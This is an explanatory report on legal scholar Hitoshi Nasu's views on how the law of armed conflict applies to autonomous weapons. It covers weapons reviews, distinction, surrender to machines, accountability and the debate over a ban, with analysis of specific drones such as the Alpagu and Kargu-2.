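# Hitoshi Nasu on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict

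## Who is Hitoshi Nasu, and how does Nasu judge whether a new weapon is lawful?

Hitoshi Nasu is a professor of law at the United States Military Academy at West Point. He specialises in the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which governs how belligerents fight. Much of his writing examines how new weapons affect old rules. He wrote first about nanotechnology, then about drones and autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon is roughly one that can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, though states have long disputed the exact definition. Nasu holds that existing law already governs such weapons and that a ban would do harm. He bases this position on a more general method for testing whether any new weapon is lawful.

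Nasu studied at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan and took a doctorate at the University of Sydney. From 2007 to 2017 Nasu taught at the Australian National University and co-directed its Centre for Military and Security Law. Nasu then held a chair at the University of Exeter before becoming a professor at West Point, with a place in both the Lieber Institute for Law and Warfare and the Robotics Research Center, according to West Point's page *Hitoshi Nasu*. Nasu's posts for *Articles of War*, the Lieber Institute's blog, state personal views and do not necessarily reflect the position of the academy, the Army or the Department of Defense, according to the notice under *Choice of Law in the Laws of War* (2026). Most of the work on new weapons described below predates the West Point appointment.

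### The law in outline

The law of armed conflict comes mainly from treaties and customary international law. Treaties bind the states that join them. Customary law is unwritten, and forms when states follow a practice consistently and accept it as legally required. The most important treaty here is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which codifies much of the modern law on attacks. States that are not parties to the Protocol, such as the United States, are bound only by those of its provisions that are also customary law.

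Weapons law determines whether a weapon is lawful in itself, regardless of who uses it or where, while targeting law determines whether a particular attack is lawful, regardless of the weapon. Weapons law prohibits poison whatever the target. It allows an ordinary rifle, but a soldier who fires one at a civilian breaks targeting law.

Targeting law has three core duties. Distinction requires attackers to attack only fighters and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The duty of precautions in attack requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify targets and limit civilian harm, including calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

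Fighters have some protection too. The enemy may not attack a person who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or sickness. Perfidy is killing, injuring or (for parties to Additional Protocol I) capturing an enemy by betraying their trust in a legal protection, for example by faking surrender. An ambush from behind camouflage is not perfidy, because the attackers have not invited such trust.

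### Old rules, new technologies

Nasu was already using this method before autonomous weapons became the main subject. In *Nanotechnology and challenges to international humanitarian law*, Nasu (2012) examined nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, under four headings: the legality of weapons, distinction, proportionality and precautions. Some of the problems came from the target rather than the weapon, because builders use nanomaterials in paint, insulation and glass, and an explosion or fire may release toxic particles that travel through air and water. An attacker who estimates civilian harm from the blast radius could therefore underestimate it.

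*New Technologies and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Nasu and McLaughlin, 2014) extended the same inquiry to other technologies. Nasu edited the fifteen-chapter book, published by T.M.C. Asser Press, with Robert McLaughlin, then a colleague at the Australian National University. The contributors consider how existing rules apply to each technology and how lawyers should interpret them in light of its characteristics. They cover cyber operations, outer space, nanotechnology, autonomous weapons and unmanned naval vehicles. Nasu wrote the chapter on nanotechnology and, with McLaughlin, the introduction. Kawai (2020), surveying the literature in a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, called the book a "comprehensive study" in passing.

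The book's question assumes that the rules exist and need interpreting. Nasu (2015) made this assumption explicit in *Nanotechnology and the Future of the Law of Weaponry*, arguing that lawyers can settle the difficulties new weapons raise by debating what the present rules mean, without demanding different rules. Nasu accepted that states could still change the law through practice and agreement. In the same article, Nasu predicted that it would take decades before autonomous weapons could comply with targeting law.

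### How a weapons review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review of new weapons. A party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, or a new way of fighting, must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. That wording matters because a weapon with a wide blast may be lawful against a column of tanks in a desert but unlawful against one tank in a market town.

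*Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reproduces the article's text with extracts from the ICRC's guide for reviewers. The guide advises reviewers to attach conditions when they approve a weapon of that sort, so that the rules of engagement include those limits. Reviewers need to consider only the weapon's normal or expected use, since soldiers can misuse almost anything. The duty to review also covers weapons that a state buys off the shelf and approved weapons that are later modified.

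Article 36 prescribes no method, but the ICRC suggests that reviewers first look for a specific ban on the weapon, either in a treaty that binds the state or in custom. If they find none, they apply the general rules that cover all weapons. If no rule applies, they turn to the Martens clause, an old treaty formula that appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

Few governments had a formal procedure for reviewing new weapons when Lawand, Coupland and Herby (2006) listed those that did in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods*, written for the ICRC. Six states had supplied the instruments that set up their reviews, while France and the United Kingdom said they carried out reviews under unreleased instructions. The United States, one of the six, set up its procedure in 1974, three years before the Protocol, which it never joined.

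Nasu reduces the general rules to two prohibitions that every state accepts as custom. The first is on indiscriminate weapons, those that affect lawful targets and civilians alike. The second is on weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Here the reviewer weighs the injury to a lawful target against the military necessity of choosing that weapon, and the people protected are chiefly soldiers, whom the enemy may lawfully kill but not by every means. (The ICRC would add a customary rule against severe and lasting damage to the environment. Nasu does not count it among the universal ones.)

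### The Alpagu drone

In July 2021 Nasu applied this scheme to the Alpagu, a small fixed-wing loitering munition that the Turkish company STM had just tested. A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it has a target, then dives at it and explodes. In *The Alpagu Autonomous Attack Drone*, an essay for the Duke University blog *Lawfire*, Nasu examined how the drone recognises a target and what it does to the person it hits.

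Nasu begins the essay by saying that Turkey, like any other state that studies, develops or acquires the drone, has a duty to review it, and he cites Article 36 of Additional Protocol I as the source of that duty. But Turkey told the United Nations in 2020 that it is not a party to the Protocol, and that states disagree about how much of it has become customary law. The ICRC argues that every state must review its weapons because no state may use illegal ones, but it qualifies this with "arguably". The two universal prohibitions bind Turkey in any case.

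Janes, the defence publisher, reports that STM has sold the Alpagu to an unnamed European member of NATO, which will mount it on armoured vehicles. All the European members except Turkey have joined the Protocol, so the buyer must conduct its own legal review.

Nasu sees a problem with target recognition, because image-processing software works best when lawful targets are visually distinctive, and many fighters are not. The software would also have to recognise civilians, the wounded and people trying to surrender, so that the drone could call off its attack. Nasu's solution is to limit the drone's use more than the law requires. A commander can restrict it to a particular kind of battlefield, or its makers can program it to engage only high-priority targets, such as people who are firing weapons. Whether the Alpagu is indiscriminate "may well be situation-dependent", and the wording of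 Article 36 permits that answer.

The drone still makes errors. Systematic errors come from its design or from how that design interacts with the surroundings. Developers can correct them, and commanders can compensate for them by narrowing the drone's use. Random errors are harder to control. According to Nasu, how reliable recognition must be was still open to debate.

STM says on its product page, *ALPAGU*, that the drone navigates by itself but that an operator controls target detection and engagement throughout. Used in that way, the Alpagu is not an autonomous weapon in the sense given above, and the operator is responsible for much of what Nasu requires of the software. The essay is best read as a review of what such a drone could do if its operator gave up that control.

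The second half of the review concerns the explosion. A small charge that detonates close to its target is unlikely to be indiscriminate, so the remaining issue is whether it causes unnecessary suffering. The rule against unnecessary suffering has no clear criteria, so Nasu's baseline is the weapons that states have already banned under it: certain explosive projectiles, expanding bullets, and weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect.

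The closest comparison is with the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes. Nasu thinks the Alpagu is arguably closer to those projectiles than earlier guided munitions were, but that it differs from them in weight and fuse. Nasu reads the ban as covering light projectiles that explode on impact with the human body.

STM, the manufacturer, later gave the drone's weight as 1,950 grammes and the warhead's as 270. If the projectile is the whole flying object, which is the natural reading, the Alpagu weighs nearly five times the ban's limit. One could argue that the drone is only a carrier and the warhead is the projectile, which would put it under the limit. On these facts Nasu's conclusion holds, but the fuse supports it more securely than the weight does. STM's *ALPAGU Ready for Duty in the Field* (2025), which announced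 that the drone had entered Turkish service, describes an electronic proximity fuse, which sets off a charge near a target and not on contact. The customary rule, as the ICRC states it, covers the use against people of bullets that explode inside the human body, and does not mention weight.

### The weapons-law paradox

Nasu was not entirely comfortable with the result. One could call the Alpagu inhumane, the essay says, because its accuracy leaves the target no chance of survival, yet it is lawful thanks to a "legal technicality". If engineers replaced the explosive with a chemical agent that only disabled a soldier temporarily, the drone would be unlawful even though it spared the soldier's life. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans toxic chemicals as a means of warfare, including those that only incapacitate.

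Nasu had named this the "weapons law paradox" in 2015 and explained it. The general principles concern what a weapon does to people, but many treaties define the weapons they ban by how they are built, and states bargain over those definitions. The 400-gramme figure marked the boundary in 1868 between artillery shells and rifle ammunition, and states thought they could do without explosives only in rifle ammunition. The definition stays the same when technology changes what a weapon can do. Another example is the 1899 declaration that prohibits expanding bullets in war. Police forces now prefer these bullets because they tend to stay in the body of the person they hit and so endanger bystanders less.

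Nasu finds two ideas of humanity beneath the law: that war should spare civilians, and that even lawful targets should not suffer certain injuries or kinds of death. For most of the law's history, a reviewer could pursue both together. Precision separates them, because a weapon that reliably kills one soldier and nobody else serves the first idea very well but perhaps serves the second badly.

Objections to gas weapons have concerned both combatants and civilians. At the Hague conference of 1899, the American delegate, Captain Mahan, objected that gassing a crew is no crueller than drowning it with a torpedo. The Russian delegate replied that some sailors survive a torpedo, whereas gas would kill everyone aboard. By the time of the Chemical Weapons Convention, on Nasu's reading, the main concern had become mass destruction and the danger to civilians. If that were the only reason for the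 ban, the ban would still cover a device that delivered an agent to one soldier and no one else, even though the reason no longer applied.

That was probably not the only reason. A comprehensive ban is useful partly because it avoids arguments over exceptions, and Nasu concedes in a footnote that states do not always ban weapons on rational grounds. They refused, for instance, to exempt self-destructing landmines. The humane chemical agent is also more hypothetical than the lethal drone. Nasu's example is the Moscow theatre siege of 2002, when Russian forces pumped an opiate through the ventilation to free hostages from Chechen separatists. More than a hundred hostages died, most of them from the gas. Nasu imagines a far more controlled dose, but the paradox depends on such a dose being possible.

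The Alpagu review uses the bans on specific weapons as a guide to what unnecessary suffering means, but the 2015 article describes the drafting of such bans as arbitrary line-drawing. A reviewer who accepts both will often have to reason by analogy from a ban that has no principle behind it. It is hard to see what else a reviewer could do, because there are no agreed criteria for the general rule against unnecessary suffering.

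Nasu also does not think that the existence of a gentler weapon obliges anyone to use it. In 2013 the legal scholar Ryan Goodman argued that the rule against unnecessary suffering forbids force that clearly brings no military benefit, so soldiers must sometimes capture an enemy they could kill. Michael Schmitt, another legal scholar, answered that states have already balanced necessity against humanity within each rule, and that neither idea adds a separate duty. Nasu sided with Schmitt and gave the example of an enemy fighter sitting in a restaurant. If a commander sends special forces to arrest the fighter, the fighter may be in a crowd by the time they arrive, and civilians may die whom an immediate drone strike would have spared. The example assumes that the restaurant is otherwise fairly empty. Still, Nasu treats the duty to capture as a possible future rule, and expects that as weapons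 become more precise, debate will move towards which ways of disabling lawful targets are acceptable.

### Artificial intelligence outside the weapon

Weapons reviews apply only to weapons, but a 2020 chapter by Nasu considered military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) more generally, including those that may never be reviewed. Nasu relied on Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, under which states undertake to respect the law and to ensure respect for it. Ensuring respect is a duty to act, and Nasu looked for practical ways to carry it out.

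Helen Stamp, a doctoral researcher at the University of Western Australia, assessed the chapter in *What Lies Beneath*, written in 2021 for a symposium on the international law blog *Opinio Juris*. In her account, the argument starts with where the technology comes from. Armed forces used to develop new technology that companies later sold to civilians, but with AI, companies usually build the system first and armed forces adapt it. The developer has no occasion to think about the law of armed conflict. By the time armed forces take an interest, the system may produce outputs that people can neither predict nor explain.

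Weapons review covers only part of this. Few states conduct reviews systematically, and a system may not count as a weapon or a method of warfare. Software that sorts surveillance images for an analyst, for example, may not count because it injures no one, even though an attack may depend on it. Even when AI is part of a weapon, a review that considers the broad circumstances of use can overlook the AI component.

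Nasu found that export controls do little better. The Arms Trade Treaty and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a set of common controls among supplier states, both have limited application, although Wassenaar covers some algorithms. The University of Exeter's *Prof Hitoshi Nasu contributes chapter on artificial intelligence and international humanitarian law* explains that governments usually design such controls around national security rather than compliance with the law of armed conflict. This leaves a gap for technology that was not developed to cause harm but can help someone commit a serious violation.

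In 2015 Nasu had found no loophole in weapons law for nanotechnology. This is compatible with the later finding, which concerns whether states have the means to apply the rules rather than what the rules cover, but the later finding is much less reassuring. Stamp called the chapter a very important contribution but thought it stopped too early. It leaves out the research on explainable AI and algorithmic accountability, which traces the human decisions behind a system from commissioning to deployment. Stamp also wanted more on the large technology companies and on who is liable when AI in a weapon leads to a violation, and suggested that developers' records might be open to inspection if a system later went into a weapon. This would help with the problem Nasu identified, because a reviewer who receives a finished commercial product has little else to go on.

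Nasu has since turned to wider questions about the law of armed conflict. In *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, Nasu (2025) separates the law as forces apply it during operations from the law as courts apply it afterwards, for prosecution and reparation, and explains how far courts can judge battlefield conduct without upsetting the law's logic. In the Articles of War post of June 2026, Nasu considers which body of rules governs a military act in the first place. On Nasu's account, troops who burn down a civilian house may have a defence of military necessity under the old rules on destroying enemy property, whereas targeting law would have protected the house.

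## Can an autonomous weapon obey the rules on attacks?

In Nasu's view, targeting law binds people rather than weapons, so a drone need not understand distinction or proportionality as long as the commander who launches it keeps it within those rules. Nasu stated this premise in a post for Articles of War, *Hunter 2-S Swarming Attack Drones* (2022). It also underlies a research project that Nasu described on Inside West Point's *Artificial Intelligence on the Modern Battlefield* (2023), a podcast episode with the roboticist Colonel Christopher Korpela. The two wanted technical parameters that engineers could program into a machine, rather than the law itself, much as rules of engagement turn law and policy into orders a soldier can follow.

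Whether an autonomous weapon can obey the rules on attacks then depends on whether a commander can predict what it will do in a particular place. Nasu analyzed this question for two drones, one that attacks people and one that attacks vehicles and aircraft.

### The Kargu-2 and the Hunter 2-S

The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that flies at its target and explodes nearby. STM, the Turkish company that makes the Alpagu, also makes the Kargu-2 and says its onboard machine-learning software lets it engage people as well as vehicles. The drone became famous in 2021, when a UN Panel of Experts reported on the civil war in Libya. The panel wrote that forces allied to the Tripoli government had hunted down Khalifa Haftar's retreating fighters with uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that the autonomous weapons could attack without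 a data link to an operator. Several news outlets asked whether a robot had killed a person unsupervised for the first time.

The panel did not establish that anyone had died in this way. Rešlová reprints the key paragraphs, with an analysis from The Verge, in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook. The word "or" in those paragraphs leaves it unclear which weapon hit whom, and a later mention of "significant casualties" seems to refer to Haftar's air-defence systems. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, told The Verge that a Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but that "we don't necessarily know if it was". Another analyst, Kallenborn, thought the panel had strongly implied that it was, but pointed out that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not it is operating autonomously.

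In *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), Nasu acknowledged this uncertainty and called the argument over a first death misguided from a humanitarian point of view. Nasu considered it more important to ask whether such drones can comply with the law and whether the forces in Libya used them lawfully, but did not claim to know the answer to the second question.

In February 2022 the Emirati company Halcon unveiled the Hunter 2-S, a fixed-wing drone about 1.25 metres long. It flies in a swarm and appears to be meant for use against armoured vehicles and military aircraft. Halcon's chief executive said that once the swarm has identified a target, the drones jointly calculate how many of them are needed to destroy it. Nasu had only such statements and press reports to rely on. According to the press reports, a human operator selects the target first. If that is right, the Hunter 2-S is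 barely an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. Its software takes over part of what planners call weaponeering, the calculation of what munitions a given target needs.

### Telling fighters from civilians

A camera records what people wear and carry. That may be enough against a uniformed army, and Nasu thought software trained on uniforms could partly satisfy the rule of distinction. But members of armed groups may wear civilian clothes in a civil war like Libya's. Civilians also lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities and regain it when they stop, often with no visible change. Sensors that detect weapons are of limited help, because a farmer who holds a rifle to defend his land looks much like a fighter.

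Nasu proposes restricting where the drone operates and what it may attack, as he does for the Alpagu. If commanders confine it to an area where they expect no civilians, and have taken all feasible precautions to make sure of that, the problem "can be almost entirely circumvented".

The share of civilians among the people an autonomous weapon would attack depends heavily on where it is used. To illustrate with figures invented for this report, not Nasu's, suppose a system detects 99% of fighters and wrongly flags 1% of civilians. In a town with 100 fighters and 9,900 civilians, it flags 99 of each, so half the people it would attack are civilians. On a stretch of front with 100 fighters and 10 civilians, it flags 99 fighters and an average of 0.1 civilians, so civilians make up about 0.1% of those it would attack. A commander can therefore learn very little from a manufacturer's accuracy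 figure without an estimate of how many fighters and civilians are present.

The arithmetic behind this remedy is sound, but the commander's estimate must still be right when the drone strikes. The remedy may also confine the drone to places where armed forces need it least. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, the ICRC told governments that forces mostly used autonomous weapons against objects, for short periods, in areas without civilians and under close supervision. It saw military interest moving towards longer missions over wider areas, including towns.

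Objects raise a similar difficulty, since a civilian car becomes a lawful target if it is full of explosives and someone is driving it to a checkpoint. The Hunter 2-S avoids this difficulty if a person has already chosen the target. Nasu distinguishes mistakes made by people from mistakes caused by the image recognition. If an analyst picks the wrong building and the drone tracks it as instructed, the autonomous function has not violated the principle of distinction. But if the image recognition causes the mistake, a commander who knew of an intolerable risk of misidentification has launched an indiscriminate attack.

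That line is harder to draw when the analyst also relies on AI, as Nasu says Israeli forces did in Gaza in May 2021. An officer who accepts a wrong suggestion from software makes a human error and also passes on a machine error. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, examines such decision-support software alongside autonomous weapons, which seems the right approach.

The philosopher Nathan Wood defends autonomous weapons on grounds close to Nasu's but goes further. Wood (2026) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that distinction governs attacks, so a weapon's limitations can rule out particular uses but not the weapon in general. For wars without uniforms, Wood proposes that a machine treat everyone as a civilian until they do something recognisably hostile, such as aiming a weapon at friendly troops. A machine following this rule would spare most armed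 farmers, but it would also miss lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by telephone, whom the law may allow soldiers to attack.

Wood's hardest example is an enemy headquarters with five to ten civilians inside. A precision bomb would kill everyone. An armed drone would kill the soldiers and perhaps three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues that a commander who knows this may still send the drone, because the attack is on the headquarters, the expected civilian deaths are proportionate, and the bomb would kill more. Under Nasu's test, the commander seems to be using a system in an environment where it is "known to mischaracterize" what it finds, which would make the attack indiscriminate.

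Wood has the stronger argument in this case, at least if the choice really is between the drone and the bomb, because it would be odd for the law to prefer the weapon that kills more civilians. But the argument depends on the attack having a single military objective, here the headquarters. When a drone searches a district for anyone with a gun, the commander can't point to such an objective, and each mistaken identification looks much more like an attack on a civilian.

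### How reliable is reliable enough?

Mistaking a mop for a rifle is a systematic error. Even after developers correct such errors, random errors remain, and a rate is the only useful way to describe them.

Courts ask what a human attacker could reasonably have believed and do not expect a numerical rate. *New capabilities in warfare* (Backstrom and Henderson, 2013), an article on the legal and engineering sides of weapons reviews, quotes the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal's version of this test from the 2003 Galić judgment. Under that version, an attacker may not attack a normally civilian object unless it is reasonable to believe that the enemy is using it to contribute to military action.

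In *LAWS Debate at the United Nations* (2021; LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems), Nasu argued that this test does not carry over to machines, because software holds no beliefs and produces only a probability by processing data statistically. Nasu therefore argued that lawyers should express software's ability to identify targets in objective, measurable terms. Later scholars have pursued similar ideas. In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025), Vestner argues that AI is making the vaguer parts of targeting law more objective. In the doctoral thesis *Combat Code Compliance* (2024), Afina examines the stages before deployment, when developers choose the data and design the system, and asks how the law should treat AI's probabilistic outputs.

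It is also hard to measure how reliably a weapon recognises targets. Backstrom and Henderson cite a 2008 finding by a US defence task force that automatic target recognition worked in the laboratory but was unreliable with real data. The technology has improved greatly since then, and Wood thinks machines can already recognise a uniform. But test conditions still differ from a battlefield, because an enemy has good reason to look unlike the training data.

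Governments also disagree about how reliable autonomous weapons must be. In 2021, according to Nasu, Canada appeared to want a "high degree" of reliability and predictability for ethical reasons. Finland warned against double standards because armed forces may keep using older, less precise weapons if states demand more of autonomous ones. Nasu sided with Finland and added that how much reliability is enough depends on context, including the munition and the surroundings.

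Finland's warning is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of Nasu's argument. If one cannot measure a machine by the standard for human belief, it is unclear how anyone could tell that a standard for machines is stricter. The obvious solution is to compare results. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had already set out three options, without choosing between them, in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), an article on surrender. One could require a machine to perform as well as soldiers actually do, as well as they would if they made every reasonable effort, or nearly perfectly. Nasu's position seems to need one of the first two, but Nasu does not say which.

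In June 2021 Nasu wrote that international law already prohibits deploying autonomous weapons that cannot comply with it. In September Nasu called for "foundational research" to define how accurate and predictable target recognition has to be. These positions are in tension, but they can both be true, because the law can rule out a very unreliable weapon without setting a numerical threshold. A system that picked civilians half the time would fail any test. But much of the law of armed conflict relies on terms like "feasible" and "excessive", which have no numerical definition. Commanders and courts apply them by asking what a reasonable person would have done, and Nasu has set that comparison aside for target identification. The existing ban therefore does not yet settle whether a commander may use a system that errs once in fifty or once in five hundred engagements. Wood's *Reliability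 Standards for Autonomous Weapons* (2024) agrees with Nasu that unreliability limits where and how forces may use a weapon without justifying a blanket conclusion, which leaves the marginal cases open too.

The rule on what to do when a target's status is in doubt might be part of the answer. In 2023 the US Department of Defense revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Nasu and Sean Watts, a colleague at West Point, objected in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). They pointed out that under Additional Protocol I a person "shall be considered" a civilian only in case of doubt, and that the drafters had deliberately replaced the word "presumed". They also thought that a legalistic presumption was better suited to a tribunal than to combat, and that its status in customary law was unsettled.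 Others welcomed the change. According to another Articles of War post in the same series, leading experts had called the old American position a "clear error".

Nasu and Watts did not mention autonomous weapons, and their practical objection is much weaker for such weapons. A frightened soldier may struggle to apply a presumption, but a programmer can make holding fire the default. The Protocol's version would be harder to program, because someone would have to decide in advance how low a probability counts as doubt.

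### Surrendering to a machine

A drone restricted to an area without civilians may still encounter fighters who are hors de combat, and is likely to if it pursues retreating troops. Nasu doubted that image processing could detect unconsciousness or internal injury. Customary law forbids ordering no quarter, meaning no mercy for those who give up. The most severe conclusion in Nasu's posts on drones is that a commander who uses such a drone, knowing it cannot spare fighters who are hors de combat, may in effect be giving that order.

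Sparrow, who was writing about ethics and left the legal questions to lawyers, would make the answer depend on how long the weapon operates after launch. A heavyweight torpedo, which may run for forty minutes, is on a "tight leash". If the enemy ship surrenders during that time, sinking it is tragic but not a crime. A weapon that loiters or roams for a long time is on a "long leash", and the person who launched it has little idea who may have surrendered since. Sparrow thinks that whether using such a weapon denies quarter depends on whether the rule requires forces to protect the chance to surrender or only forbids them to deny it on purpose. Nasu's argument from the commander's knowledge tends to support the first reading.

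Wood is more lenient. A pilot who strafes a trench cannot tell who is already wounded, and the law does not expect the pilot to, so Wood would judge a drone by what its sensors and distance allow. A high-flying system would meet this standard more easily than a quadcopter that approaches one person with its camera running.

The dispute over whether machines can recognise surrender is also partly about what surrender is. Sparrow thinks a machine would have to recognise intentions, because the signals of surrender vary with context and an enemy may fake them. Wood replies that the law protects someone who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the attacker has no duty to guess at hidden intentions. Wood thinks machines can recognise physical patterns such as raised hands and a discarded weapon.

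A discarded rifle is the easiest of these signals for a machine to detect, but it is unreliable. A wounded fighter may be unable to throw the rifle away, and an unhurt one can drop it, wait for the drone to leave and pick it up again. Nasu observed that this trick is generally not perfidy, because fooling a drone does not kill, injure or capture anyone. Sparrow called the same conduct "unethical and illegal", but Nasu's reading follows the treaty's wording more closely. Sparrow also conceded in a footnote that fighters who surrender to a machine, with no troops nearby to take them prisoner, may be entitled to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time.

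Nasu thought the loophole mattered because it could ruin the military value of autonomous weapons. Diplomats had concentrated on how commanders control the machine and had neglected how it treats the people it attacks. Nasu proposed a universally recognised surrender protocol that machines could identify and carry out, linked to some means of taking the surrendering person out of action. The protocol would have to be more elaborate than a white flag, but Nasu did not design it.

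Sparrow had considered something similar, a beacon that transmits an agreed surrender signal, and found it plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. It is hard to imagine every infantry soldier carrying one, let alone every insurgent. If the beacon became the only way to surrender to a machine, soldiers who lost theirs could not surrender to it. If other signals also counted, the machine would still have to recognise them. The same dilemma would arise with Nasu's protocol.

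Limiting a drone to vehicles does not remove the problem of recognising surrender, since vehicles have crews. Nasu's analysis of the Hunter 2-S does not discuss how those crews would surrender. Their surrender may be easier for a machine to recognise, because tank crews conventionally reverse the turret, open the hatches and climb out.

### Calling off the attack

"Shift cold" is a military term for steering a munition away from its target after release. A laser-guided bomb that shifts cold still lands somewhere, whereas a drone might break off and go back to circling. Aborting would then have few drawbacks, and Nasu thinks this could change what the law requires. The duty of precautions covers only what is feasible, and using a weapon that nobody can recall is not necessarily unlawful. Once a workable abort function exists, however, commanders may have to consider using it.

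The idea of calling off an attack after launch was not new in 2022. Backstrom and Henderson mention the British Fire Shadow, a loitering munition whose makers advertised in 2008 that an operator could abort an attack and return it to circling. Nasu envisages software that does this without an operator, for example when the object in view does not match the one the operator selected. A drone with such software might even catch human mistakes such as wrong coordinates, which Nasu considers a strong ethical argument for building it. Nasu could not tell whether the Hunter 2-S can do any of this. On the Inside West Point podcast, Korpela went further, guessing that firing ordinary artillery shells might be illegal in twenty years because no one can call them back.

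Critics often doubt that a machine could ever judge proportionality. Nasu answers that the question does not arise where no civilians are present. This is nearly right, but the rule also covers damage to civilian objects, so an attack on an evacuated village still requires a judgment about the damage to its houses.

Where civilians may be present, Nasu would have people set the acceptable level of harm when they select the target, and have the attacking force watch for new arrivals. People would still weigh the expected harm against the value of the target, but they would do so earlier, and that value may change before the attack. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) write in the SIPRI study *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that states have yet to settle, among other questions, how far ahead people may make such evaluations.

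### Who answers for a mistake?

Nasu denies that AI creates an accountability gap. States must ensure respect for the law, and commanders are "always accountable" for the weapons they employ, whether or not a human supervises those weapons. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, has long argued that there is a gap. A commander can be convicted if they intended a crime, or if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing one and did nothing. But a machine cannot commit a crime, the group argues, and the commander may have had no way to foresee what it would do, so there may be nobody to convict.

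Nasu is right that the existing rules apply to a commander who sends a Kargu-2 into a crowded market or ignores a fault that testers have reported. Human Rights Watch is worried about errors that nobody foresaw, which its argument addresses and Nasu's does not. A commander who took every feasible precaution may have to explain the decision but has probably broken no rule. Nasu comes close to admitting this in the Hunter 2-S post, which notes that the law does not regulate unintended casualties from human error beyond the duty to take feasible precautions. The same must hold for unforeseen errors by a machine.

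Wood treats the lack of a culprit as evidence that there was no violation, because if neither the commander nor the machine broke the rule, nobody did. Campaigners would say that this describes the gap in responsibility without closing it. But a soldier who kills a civilian through an honest and reasonable mistake commits no war crime either, and few people think soldiers should be banned for that reason.

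The comparison holds less well when the error is in software, because every copy may repeat it. After the first death it causes, the error is no longer unforeseen, and a commander who uses the same system again without a correction is in a much worse legal position. This depends on investigators being able to reconstruct what the system did. Boulanin and colleagues list the ability to trace a weapon's effects back to the people responsible as one of three conditions for respecting the law.

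## Should autonomous weapons be banned or kept under human control?

Campaigners have pressed for a treaty against autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Governments discuss the idea in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed work. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that 29 countries were calling for a prohibition.

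Nasu and the West Point roboticist Korpela argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate* that a ban would be ineffective and inhumane and would weaken law-abiding states. The article was probably published in June or July 2022, since it cites a general's remark of 25 May and refers to an upcoming July meeting of the experts, and the group's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists a session on 25–29 July.

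### The case against a ban

Nasu and Korpela repeat Nasu's point that existing law already prohibits unpredictable or unreliable autonomous weapons. They add that anyone who uses such a weapon knowing it cannot reliably single out military targets commits a war crime. Human Rights Watch doubts that fully autonomous weapons could ever meet the rules on distinction and proportionality. Nasu and Korpela regard meeting those rules as an engineering problem, and think a treaty against indiscriminate use would add nothing to existing law.

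Some supporters of a ban accept part of this. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell wrote that supporters consider the weapons already unlawful and want an express prohibition to publicise the danger. O'Connell says they worry most that programmers cannot know what a learning system will have learned by the time someone deploys it.

Events in Geneva give reason to doubt Nasu and Korpela's claim that the law already clearly bans autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans these weapons and those that target people, and restricts all other autonomous weapons. The ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support among the experts in 2026 but did not get into their final text, according to the ICRC's account in the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun), *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*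 (2026). If the existing ban were as clear as Nasu and Korpela say, governments should have found it easy to write down. Some may have objected only to the vagueness of "unpredictable", but then the existing rule is vague too, and a treaty could make it clearer.

The moral objection to autonomous weapons would apply even if they never made a mistake. It holds that nobody should be killed in an attack unless a person has judged the attack to be right, and that a machine matching sensor data to a pattern makes no such judgement. O'Connell describes mechanised killing as an affront to human dignity even when the weapon complies with the law.

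Nasu and Korpela reply that surface-to-air missiles and loitering munitions can already operate without a human in the loop once activated. Those weapons make no complex ethical choices either, and no treaty prohibits them. But air-defence crews fire at aircraft and missiles, while the dignity objection is mainly about machines that select people as targets. The ICRC's proposed ban makes the same distinction.

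Artillery is a harder case for the objectors. Nasu observed in Articles of War in 2021 that modern forces often attack without a line of sight or any direct observation of the target, which is how artillery usually fires. Nasu was writing about uncertainty, but the point also applies to this objection. Gunners who shell a grid square know nothing about the individuals in it, and it is not obvious that shelling those people shows them more respect than attacking them with a drone would.

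An objector can answer that somebody still decided to shell that place at that moment. This answer preserves the objection but narrows it. The wrong then lies in an attack that nobody specifically decided on, and the argument no longer depends on the victim's individuality. The experts made a similar distinction in their 2026 definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, which excludes weapons for which the person who plans or carries out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing.

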